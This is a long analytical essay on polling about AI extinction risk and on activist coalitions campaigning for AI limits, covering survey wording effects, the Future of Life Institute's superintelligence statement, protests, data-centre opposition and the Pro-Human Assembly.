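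Asking people to pick from a list of dangers produces far lower numbers for AI than asking about AI alone, because respondents have to choose among the dangers. When YouGov gave people in several Western countries such a list, between 9 and 16 percent included robots or AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, while between 53 and 65 percent included nuclear war. People can be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

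The British figure of 9 percent is probably out of date, because the figures from the Existential Risk Observatory's open question to Americans have risen sharply since 2024.

### Believing it and ranking it

Voters can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

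These figures imply that only about two in every 27 voters who expected extinction, or roughly 7 percent, ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Rounding makes the 7 percent imprecise, but expecting extinction evidently did little to make voters give AI a higher priority.

The data are not enough to conclude that people don't care. Voters could name only two issues, so someone who can't pay her rent may put prices first and still be afraid of AI. She may believe that no politician could prevent the catastrophe, which Witte would call low response efficacy. Or she may never have considered the question before the survey and made up an answer on the spot. The last explanation would be the most troubling for anyone who relies on polls, because it would also apply to the 63 and 73 percent.

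The survey also came before the July attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI may have become more salient since then.

### Reasons for rejecting the 2023 statement

A closed question doesn't show why people choose an answer. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that in a first survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the researchers showed the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers, 31 percent disagreed.

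Of those who disagreed, 36 percent (about 11 percent of the whole sample) wrote that other priorities mattered more, 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 22 percent wrote that AI was not a threat yet, and 9 percent thought people would stay in control of it. People could give more than one reason.

The statement may have invited the most common objection by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Many comments mentioned them. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and another thought it a little extreme to compare the two. Rethink Priorities notes that readers might take "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that governments should include it in their plans. Someone who rejects the first meaning might still support action on AI.

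But the comparison can't be the whole explanation, because people also brought up dangers that the statement leaves out, especially climate change, and many argued that other threats were more immediate. The words "global priority" alone may have made them think of a ranking. Younger people were also more likely than older ones to object that other things mattered more (43 versus 28 percent), although everyone had read the same comparison.

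The study also doesn't show that the comparison reduced overall support for the statement. The researchers analysed the comments of people who disagreed, so they didn't count how many people agreed because the mention of nuclear war made the danger sound serious. A fair test would show half the sample the full sentence and the other half a version that stops after "global priority". If the comparison reduces support, more people should agree with the shorter version, and it should draw fewer comments about other priorities.

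Some comments showed mistakes that percentages alone would not have shown. Several people believed an AI can do only what its programmers tell it to, and one didn't see why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. Others thought AI posed no danger because it couldn't yet cause extinction, without considering how long preparing might take.

### Pause, slow down or carry on

Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what should be done about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether people would support an immediate pause until safety is proven. In Politico's poll, respondents chose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options on pace. In a Fox News poll, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), respondents chose between careful development and rapid development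 to stay ahead of countries like China.

| Choice offered | Date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause until safety is proven | 2025 | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Careful or rapid development | December 2025 | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pause or continue | September 2026 | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Four options on pace | September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

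Support for halting development ranged from 30 percent to nearly two-thirds across polls. The lowest figure comes from the poll that offered "slow down" as a separate answer. When the only choices are to pause or continue, many people who want a slower pace probably choose the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Campaigners who say most Americans want a pause are relying on the most favourable question, which came from an organisation that wants one. An opponent could cite the 30 percent to say most Americans don't want a pause, but that omits the 47 percent beside it. At least 77 percent in that poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

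Support for caution remains high when the question mentions a downside. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81 percent prioritized safety over staying at the forefront of AI, while 14 percent prioritized the forefront. These questions describe the downsides abstractly, and a question that named a lost factory or a Chinese lead in weapons might get a different answer.

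### The claim that concern fell from 67 to 36 percent

According to a claim attributed to the Seismic Foundation, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. These figures show a trend only if both polls asked the same question, offered the same answers and sampled similar people, so the claim can't count as evidence of a change in opinion until someone compares the two questions. If the drop is real, it would suggest that people get used to warnings or stop believing them.

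A gap of this size can come from asking different questions, even if nobody has changed their mind. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but only 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents when asked whether these or human misuse concerned them more. If the two questions had been asked in different years, someone comparing the answers could have reported a 40-point drop. The gap between 67 and 36 percent would have the same explanation if the first figure came from a question about AI alone and the second from a choice among several dangers.

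Questions that pollsters do repeat show smaller changes, mostly in the opposite direction. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent in the year to March 2026. The share who expect fewer jobs rose by 14 points to 70 percent. Gallup (2026) found a smaller increase on its question about jobs, from 73 to 79 percent. None of these questions is about loss of control, so the results don't refute the claim, but a fall of 31 points would not fit their pattern.

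Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and names two repeated YouGov surveys among the few exceptions. One is about workers' fears for their own jobs, and the other is about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

### Whether people tell the risks apart

Quinnipiac's question is the simplest test of whether people can choose between misuse and something like loss of control, and most could. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, 33 percent about autonomous agents, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

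Even if all of the 33 percent of Americans who chose agents were among the 73 percent concerned about human survival, another 40 percent were concerned about survival without being more worried about AI acting on its own. Many of them may have been thinking of a terrorist or a government using AI as a powerful tool. A campaign against loss of control therefore can't assume that all 73 percent share its fear.

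People also distinguish between the harms AI does now. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) describes, 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps, a gap of 50 points. The gap was 35 points for jobs, 15 for the national economy and only four for voters' own lives. If people applied a single feeling about AI to everything, the gaps would be much more similar.

The most detailed comparison is by Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked 400 registered American voters and about 120 AI researchers to rate the likelihood and, separately, the impact of 18 scenarios, including biased systems, financial collapse, terrorists with AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, but both groups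 rated existential risks as much less likely and much more damaging than economic or ethical ones.

Voters in that study therefore distinguished probable harms from disastrous ones, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated immediate and existential risks as having about the same impact. The voters may have seen the difference in scale more easily because they rated specific scenarios.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also grouped risks into clusters, putting two together if people who rated one as likely tended to rate the other as likely, with a correlation above 0.5. Voters and researchers shared several clusters, such as one for misuse and one for catastrophes. Voters' ratings also linked misuse with geopolitical risks, geopolitical risks with catastrophes, and both misuse and catastrophes with financial meltdown. These links were mostly absent among the researchers.

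These links have at least three possible explanations. Voters may believe that one harm leads to another, for example that an arms race leads to a catastrophic war. They may have only a vague idea of each scenario and rate similar-sounding ones alike. Or some people may give high ratings to everything, which produces correlations even if they don't think one harm causes another. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to ask people why they gave the ratings they did.

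The researchers are also a doubtful standard of comparison, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and only 1.5 percent took part. Their abstract goes too far in claiming that the findings effectively nullify the debate over near-term and long-term risks, since people who see both kinds of danger can still disagree about how much money or effort each should get.

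In March 2026, 65 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Almost the same share saw at least a moderate risk of destruction in Politico's September poll. A commentator at Talking Points Memo reads these results as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". The reasons people gave support this reading, since Birnbaum reports that they mainly mentioned electricity costs, water use and noise.

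But the same person can have both reasons. If the 65 and 63 percent figures described the same population at the same time, at least 28 percent would have to hold both views, because the figures add up to 128, and as many as 63 percent could. At the low end, a coalition against AI would unite mostly different people. At the high end, it would consist mostly of people who are angry at the same companies for two reasons. To find out, a pollster would have to ask one sample both questions and publish the overlap.

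People can also mean different things by words such as "unsafe" and "control". In Civiqs' 2025 survey *Public Perceptions of AI*, Americans who considered AI unsafe explained why in their own words, and their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. "Too little control" here means that governments and companies don't supervise AI enough, which is different from what AI safety researchers mean by "loss of control".

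People's own sense of how well they understand AI is also not a very good guide to what they know. A July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), suggests that using AI raises people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

### Causes and votes

A poll can't show which message produced an opinion. In the weeks before the September polls, Americans could have read about rogue agents, a researcher's resignation, Amodei's essay and the campaigns against data centres. Someone who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned might have been responding to any of these, or to something much older, such as a film they saw years ago.

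The summer's news may not have raised concern about AI. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 55 percent expected more harm in March and 53 percent in September, although the attack on Hugging Face and most of the year's best-known warnings came in between. People may have become more worried about survival while their view of AI in daily life stayed the same. Showing that would require an earlier answer to the same question about survival, and even then a rise could have several causes.

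Predicting votes from stated fears is harder still, partly because the partisan pattern depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That 24-point gap is more than twice the gap between Harris and Trump voters in Politico's question about the destruction of humanity, although YouGov grouped people by party and Politico by vote. A strategist might conclude from the YouGov poll that AI risk is a Democratic issue, and from the Politico poll that both parties share the fear.

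Trump has played down the danger, yet 44 percent of his voters in a Politico poll favoured a pause. They voted for him in 2024, before most of the events that put AI extinction in the daily news, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored a fear they already had. Researchers could learn more by showing voters pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and health care vary at random, and measuring how often the position on AI changes the choice. Real elections seldom isolate one issue this way. If both candidates in a district support its new data centre and neither mentions extinction, a voter who fears it can't express that fear by choosing between them.

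## Combined messages in petitions, protests and coalitions

Between elections, people who worry about AI can sign a petition, join a march or object to a local data centre. Organisers of such campaigns can put many concerns into one message, or they can unite different kinds of people behind one demand, each for their own reasons. Four campaigns since October 2025 used one or both approaches. The British group ControlAI took a warning about extinction directly to legislators, using neither approach.

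### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls in one sentence for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. A preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and extinction, but signatories all endorse the same demand, whichever of these concerns they share.

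The statement mainly united many kinds of people behind one demand. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 initial signatories. By that evening the Institute reported over 15,000, and by late July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A separate list of the Institute's open letters seems to give 134,015, so the total is uncertain.

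The Institute wanted to create "common knowledge" of the opposition, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence would know how many others do. This could help even if the statement changed nobody's mind. For example, a conservative legislator who sees Bannon's name beside Hinton's learns that she can agree with Hinton without breaking with other conservatives.

The signatories wanted somewhat different things, though. Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to reach for it at all. The Institute's accompanying poll had the same division inside its headline figure. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent would allow it once there was confirmation that it was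 safe and controllable. Together they make the 64 percent in the press release. (The Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Five percent of respondents chose unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else, which would include people with no opinion.

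No prohibition followed. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before, and the US government continued to oppose such limits.

### The London march

In late February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. A former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had set it up a few months before the march.

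Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that the crowd peaked at 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a small-group discussion afterwards about participants' fears. The protest was the largest on AI in Britain so far. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

The march combined different concerns and different groups of people. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, and its organising director also warned about autonomous weapons. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies copy artists' work. Many others brought up water and data centres, partly because Global Action Plan, which was coordinating data-centre protests that weekend, supported the march.

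PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that its members disagreed about much but had all concluded that AI should "slow down". One musician, however, wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, which would restrict what people do with it without necessarily slowing its development. Neither the pause nor the assemblies became law.

### Local opposition to data centres

The largest American movement against the AI industry is mostly about the construction of data centres. A technology entrepreneur who wants AI safety campaigners to learn from the movement reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres in 2026, more than double the number at the start of the year. By his figures, opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

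These campaigns usually combine several concerns (water, electricity bills, noise, the landscape) behind one local demand for the authorities to refuse a particular project. People with different politics can support that demand without having an opinion about AI. In New Mexico, Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a first-time candidate who ran for local office opposing a $165 billion data centre.

The dollar figures show that residents can win, but the effect on AI is smaller than they suggest, because a company that loses in one county can often build in another. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI and also disputes what he considers myths about data centres, says the large companies mostly build elsewhere. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if the companies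 built none of the blocked centres in other places.

Companies also train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked any of them. Most of the data centres that campaigns have blocked would have run existing models for customers. Blocking them makes AI slower and more expensive to use but hardly affects the development that extinction campaigners fear.

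### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute also spent 2026 building a standing coalition. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes a conference in New Orleans that January, where about 90 church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and Trump supporters met without knowing beforehand who else would be there. The conference produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. Its 33 principles cover issues including superintelligence, monopolies, children, privacy and liability, and more than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it.

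On 15 September, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the coalition's Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Hollywood actors, clergy and parents of children who died by suicide after talking to chatbots attended. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) reports that the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten did too. The Assembly brought together many kinds of people and concerns without uniting them behind one demand.

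Sanders spoke first and called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon spoke next and said, "We're not doomers." He wanted to stop all exchange of chips and knowledge with China and to send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories. Curi (2026) concluded in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on which ones.

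Some politicians acted within days. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026). On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The newspaper thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders had announced the bill from the Assembly's stage, so he must have planned it before hearing the other speakers.

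### ControlAI's direct approach

ControlAI warned British legislators about extinction directly. Its team of three persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to support AI safety measures publicly, without gathering a crowd or listing other harms. This is an impressive result for such a small team, but the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and a promised British AI bill remains stalled.

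The audience helps to explain ControlAI's success. A legislator who meets a campaigner in private can ask what "loss of control" means and hear an answer, as Jeffrey Ladish's listeners in bars can. She can also vote and speak in Parliament, so she has little reason to doubt that acting would make a difference. People who read a leaflet at home have neither advantage. ControlAI's success with legislators therefore doesn't contradict the tests by Social Change Lab and Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last with the general public.

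It also shows the limit of an approach that doesn't involve the public. A legislator risks little by signing a statement, but voting against her party or a large industry is riskier, and she may do it only if she thinks her voters care.

### Marchers and signatures

People who argue about combining causes often compare the London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the march, while more than 1,800 signed the petition against a proposed data centre, and the project did not go ahead. Some campaigners take this as proof that people mobilise over local harms but not over extinction.

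The petition and the march differed in more than their message, so comparing them doesn't isolate the message's effect. Marching takes more time and money than signing a petition. The residents were also petitioning about a single proposal that a local authority could refuse, whereas no single office in London could grant a pause. A petition about a waste incinerator might have done just as well. The marchers had also heard about artists, water and corporate power, so the march didn't test the extinction message alone.

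To measure the effect of the message alone, organisers could advertise the same march in 40 similar towns, using leaflets about extinction in a randomly chosen half and leaflets about extinction and jobs in the rest. They could then count how many people came from each town. None of the four campaigns ran a test like this.

These cases show that Sanders and Bannon will share a platform, that residents can stop a building, and that three people can win over a hundred legislators. We can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed, because coalitions that fail early rarely make the news. The October statement and the Assembly also had the same organiser and some of the same members, so they aren't fully independent successes.

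### The case for combining

The simplest argument for coalitions is that the AI safety movement is too small on its own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, says AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. Unions can call strikes, and parents and residents can vote out a local official.

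Another reason to combine messages is that separate grievances may look too small to act on. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025 by a writer at Social Change Lab, argued that resistance to AI was still fragmented. Hollywood writers had gone on strike, Google employees had protested against a military contract, and activists had used the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit to campaign against facial recognition. The writer wanted a movement to connect these with insiders' warnings about existential risk, much as climate campaigners had connected local problems.

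People with different fears can also make the same demands. Someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears extinction may both want an independent regulator. McCoy argues that job losses, surveillance and the danger of losing control of AI also share a cause, which is a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. This explanation is contestable, because a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a superintelligent system.

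The most ambitious argument is that concern about a harm close to home leads people to the larger subject of AI risk. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. A father might join a campaign about chatbots because of his daughter, learn that developers can't reliably control what a chatbot tells her, and then ask what happens when they build something far more capable.

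### Do people who come for one concern take up another?

There is little evidence for this last step. Transformer concedes there are no hard numbers showing that broadening the movement makes regulation easier to pass, and nobody has published a study that follows supporters of one AI campaign to see whether they join another.

Some people have come to AI risk from other concerns. Frieda Lurken moved from Extinction Rebellion to Pull the Plug. Sanders is a more prominent example. *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* (Sanders, 2025) began with billionaires, the economy, war, the environment and children, and only then raised the fear that a superintelligent AI might take control of the planet. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and by September he was calling AI an existential threat. But he had already discussed AI privately with Hinton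 before writing the article, which most people who dislike a data centre will never do. Sherman took the opposite route. He knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article about extinction in *Time*.

Masley points to a poll by the news site Heatmap that let people write as much as they liked about why they opposed data centres. Very few gave reasons related to AI safety. This counts against the idea that the movement already contains hidden demand for rules on advanced AI. It is weaker evidence against the side-road argument, which is a prediction about what residents will care about after campaigners have talked to them.

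Masley also suspects that some secondary messages make people less receptive to warnings about powerful AI. People who believe that every prompt wastes a shocking amount of energy tend to conclude that AI is both dirty and useless. Some refuse to try it, so they never see how quickly it improves, and warnings about powerful AI sound to them like advertising. He bases this on people he has met, but the mechanism is plausible, and campaigners who hope to recruit residents should find out how many think this way.

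British internet law shows that public anger about an immediate harm can help produce a broad law. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, that anger focused on what Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than children and self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This can happen without any change in what supporters care about, since ministers and officials wrote the broader parts.

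Researchers could test directly whether new members of data-centre groups can be drawn into action on advanced AI. They could recruit several hundred of them, invite a random half to a talk about loss of control, and ask all of them six months later what worries them about AI and what they have done about it. If the invited half had written to a representative about advanced AI more often than the other half, that would be some evidence that such a move is possible.

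### Incompatible remedies

Allies who share a fear may want opposite things done about it. If the United States followed Bannon and cut all contact over AI, the treaty Sanders wants would be harder to negotiate. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative writer was startled by how closely Sanders's article matched his own fears about jobs, privacy and powerful companies. But he noticed that Sanders had proposed no policies, and suspected the two of them would soon disagree on policy.

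Coalitions can survive such disagreements if their members support one measure without having to agree on others. Bannon signed the October statement, so he and Sanders both want a prohibition on superintelligence in some form. They can support it without agreeing on China policy. Their disagreement over China becomes a problem again if the prohibition needs China's cooperation to work, as many who worry about extinction believe.

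Politicians may also grant the easiest demand and ignore the rest. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes turning AI safety into an "omnicause" because he expects any resulting law to leave out extinction. Masley thinks a politician who supports a data-centre moratorium can claim to have dealt with AI, which may make a later bill on the models themselves seem unnecessary. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate about AI in any case and will listen to whichever groups turn up. He thinks campaigners who stay out of coalitions to protect their issue are the least likely to get it into law.

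### Weak claims and lost credibility

When a message makes several claims, critics can choose which one to attack. Sanders's article repeats a forecast that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including 89 percent of fast-food workers. An opponent can attack that forecast without mentioning loss of control. Unlike the dilution effect, this doesn't depend on readers weighing evidence badly, because they may never hear the stronger claim defended.

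Leaving out the other concerns doesn't remove the problem, however, since critics may consider extinction the easiest target. On the day before the Assembly, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. The House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from electricity costs linked to data centres. A campaigner who had warned about electricity bills as well as extinction could therefore respond by pointing to a concern that Trump's own party took seriously, but one who had warned only about extinction would have had no such response.

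Masley's objection is about trust. He describes an influential news story whose headline implied that a data centre's daily water use had dried up people's taps, when the story was about the centre's construction. He argues that people who already make astonishing claims about the future need to be especially reliable about simple facts that anyone can check. A listener who discovers that the water claim is false may assume that the extinction argument is just as unreliable.

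This is a good argument against false claims, but it doesn't rule out combining true ones. A campaigner can talk about noise or electricity prices and leave out the claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water. Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that uses the bad statistics. No one has tested how far distrust spreads from one claim to another, or whether people blame a whole coalition for one member's mistake.

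A member's public statements can embarrass a coalition. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language. His main concern was extinction, so a campaign only about extinction would have had the same problem.

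### Capture by one party

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning. Almost everyone has a reason to want a liveable planet, yet in America the issue became associated with the left. The essay blames companies that stood to lose from climate policy and spent decades presenting the issue as left-wing, and activists who helped them by commenting on every other left-wing issue.

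Events in September gave some support to this fear. Bannon and Rice had both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier, but the prohibition was becoming a Democratic project. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted their bill to be a top priority for Democrats if they won back Congress. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

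But the essay's advice is narrower than its title suggests. It asks AI safety campaigners to keep quiet about subjects unrelated to AI, such as housing policy and the Middle East. Child safety and job losses are AI issues, and the essay recommends giving each side "a native reason to care". Combining concerns that appeal to different parties can therefore protect against capture. The Future of Life Institute has worked with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, on protecting families from companion chatbots. That partnership would have been less likely if the institute had talked only about global treaties.

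Such alliances also reduce support on each side. The World Socialist Web Site condemned Sanders and the unions for joining hands with the "fascist right". Campaigners can't easily tell how many left-wing supporters feel the same way, because those who leave quietly don't publish their objections.

### Conflationary alliances

The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a coalition "conflationary" when its members unite around a word that they understand differently. His example was "consciousness". Many people agree that consciousness is valuable, but their agreement depends on leaving the word undefined. When Critch asked people what they meant by it, they described quite different experiences.

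The word "superintelligence" worked this way for some signatories of an October 2025 statement. Stuart Russell described the statement as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that could cause human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that when big companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements. Companies can build the AI Gordon-Levitt described without building a system that outperforms humans at everything, so a law that satisfied Russell could still allow it.

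Trump has since made the meaning of "superintelligence" even less clear by telling the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If that usage spreads, a campaign to ban superintelligence may sound like a campaign to ban AI.

Members of most political coalitions cooperate without agreeing on definitions. A precise text can also take the place of a shared understanding. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* gives the bill's definition, which covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or has the capability to destroy or disempower humanity. Anyone who supports the bill supports that definition, whatever they had in mind before.

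This answer works better for modest laws than for drastic ones. Some campaigners concerned about extinction want governments to limit private ownership of advanced chips or to stop frontier development worldwide. They doubt that politicians would keep to such a policy under pressure unless both the politicians and the public understood the reason for it. An ally who thought she was voting against chatbots for children would have little reason to defend the policy once that problem was solved.

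### What four allies would accept as victory

The four members of an invented coalition make typical demands. The details for the first two come from the Pro-Human AI Declaration and its supplement.

- **A trade union** wants the right to bargain over how employers introduce AI, along with limits on harmful uses at work.
- **A parents' group** wants companies to test chatbots for harm to mental health before release, and to face legal liability if they exploit children's emotional attachment.
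- **A data-centre opponent** wants the local authority to refuse the project beside her house. She would accept lower bills and less noise as a partial success.
- **An extinction campaigner** wants no one to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it.

The table shows how far each of six laws would satisfy them.

| Law | Union | Parents' group | Data-centre opponent | Extinction campaigner |
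|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining rights and limits on AI at work | Yes | No | No | No |
| Testing and liability for chatbots | No | Yes | No | No |
| Protection from higher electricity bills | No | No | Partly | No |
| National moratorium on new data centres | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, within the US |
| **One act with bargaining rights, chatbot rules, a local veto on data centres and a ban on superintelligence** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes, within the US** |

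A policy that partly meets several groups' aims can easily be mistaken for a sign that they agree. A moratorium on data centres might slow the spread of AI at work, but it could also cost building workers their jobs. It would restrict the computing power available for advanced AI, although companies could continue in existing centres or abroad. Masley, who is sceptical of state bans, thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. Sanders and Casar's pause would delay more capable systems, but employers and children could keep using existing ones.

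Only the last law satisfies all four, because it combines four laws into one. Combining them may still increase support, since Americans supported climate policy more when it came with housing and jobs. But each addition can also lose supporters. For example, a free-market conservative who wants to ban superintelligence may refuse to vote for a law that also strengthens unions.

The real coalition has the same gaps. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, supported "the spirit" of the Pro-Human AI Declaration through its Tech Institute but attached a supplement with eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions data centres, electricity or water, so even if all of them became law, a data centre could still be built next door to a resident who opposed it.

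Before forming a coalition, the four allies would need to decide what each will do if a government offers to meet only that ally's demand. If Congress protects households from higher electricity bills, some residents will have what they wanted. Whether they stay to campaign on superintelligence depends on whether they have come to care about it. The union and the parents would face the same choice once their own demands were met.
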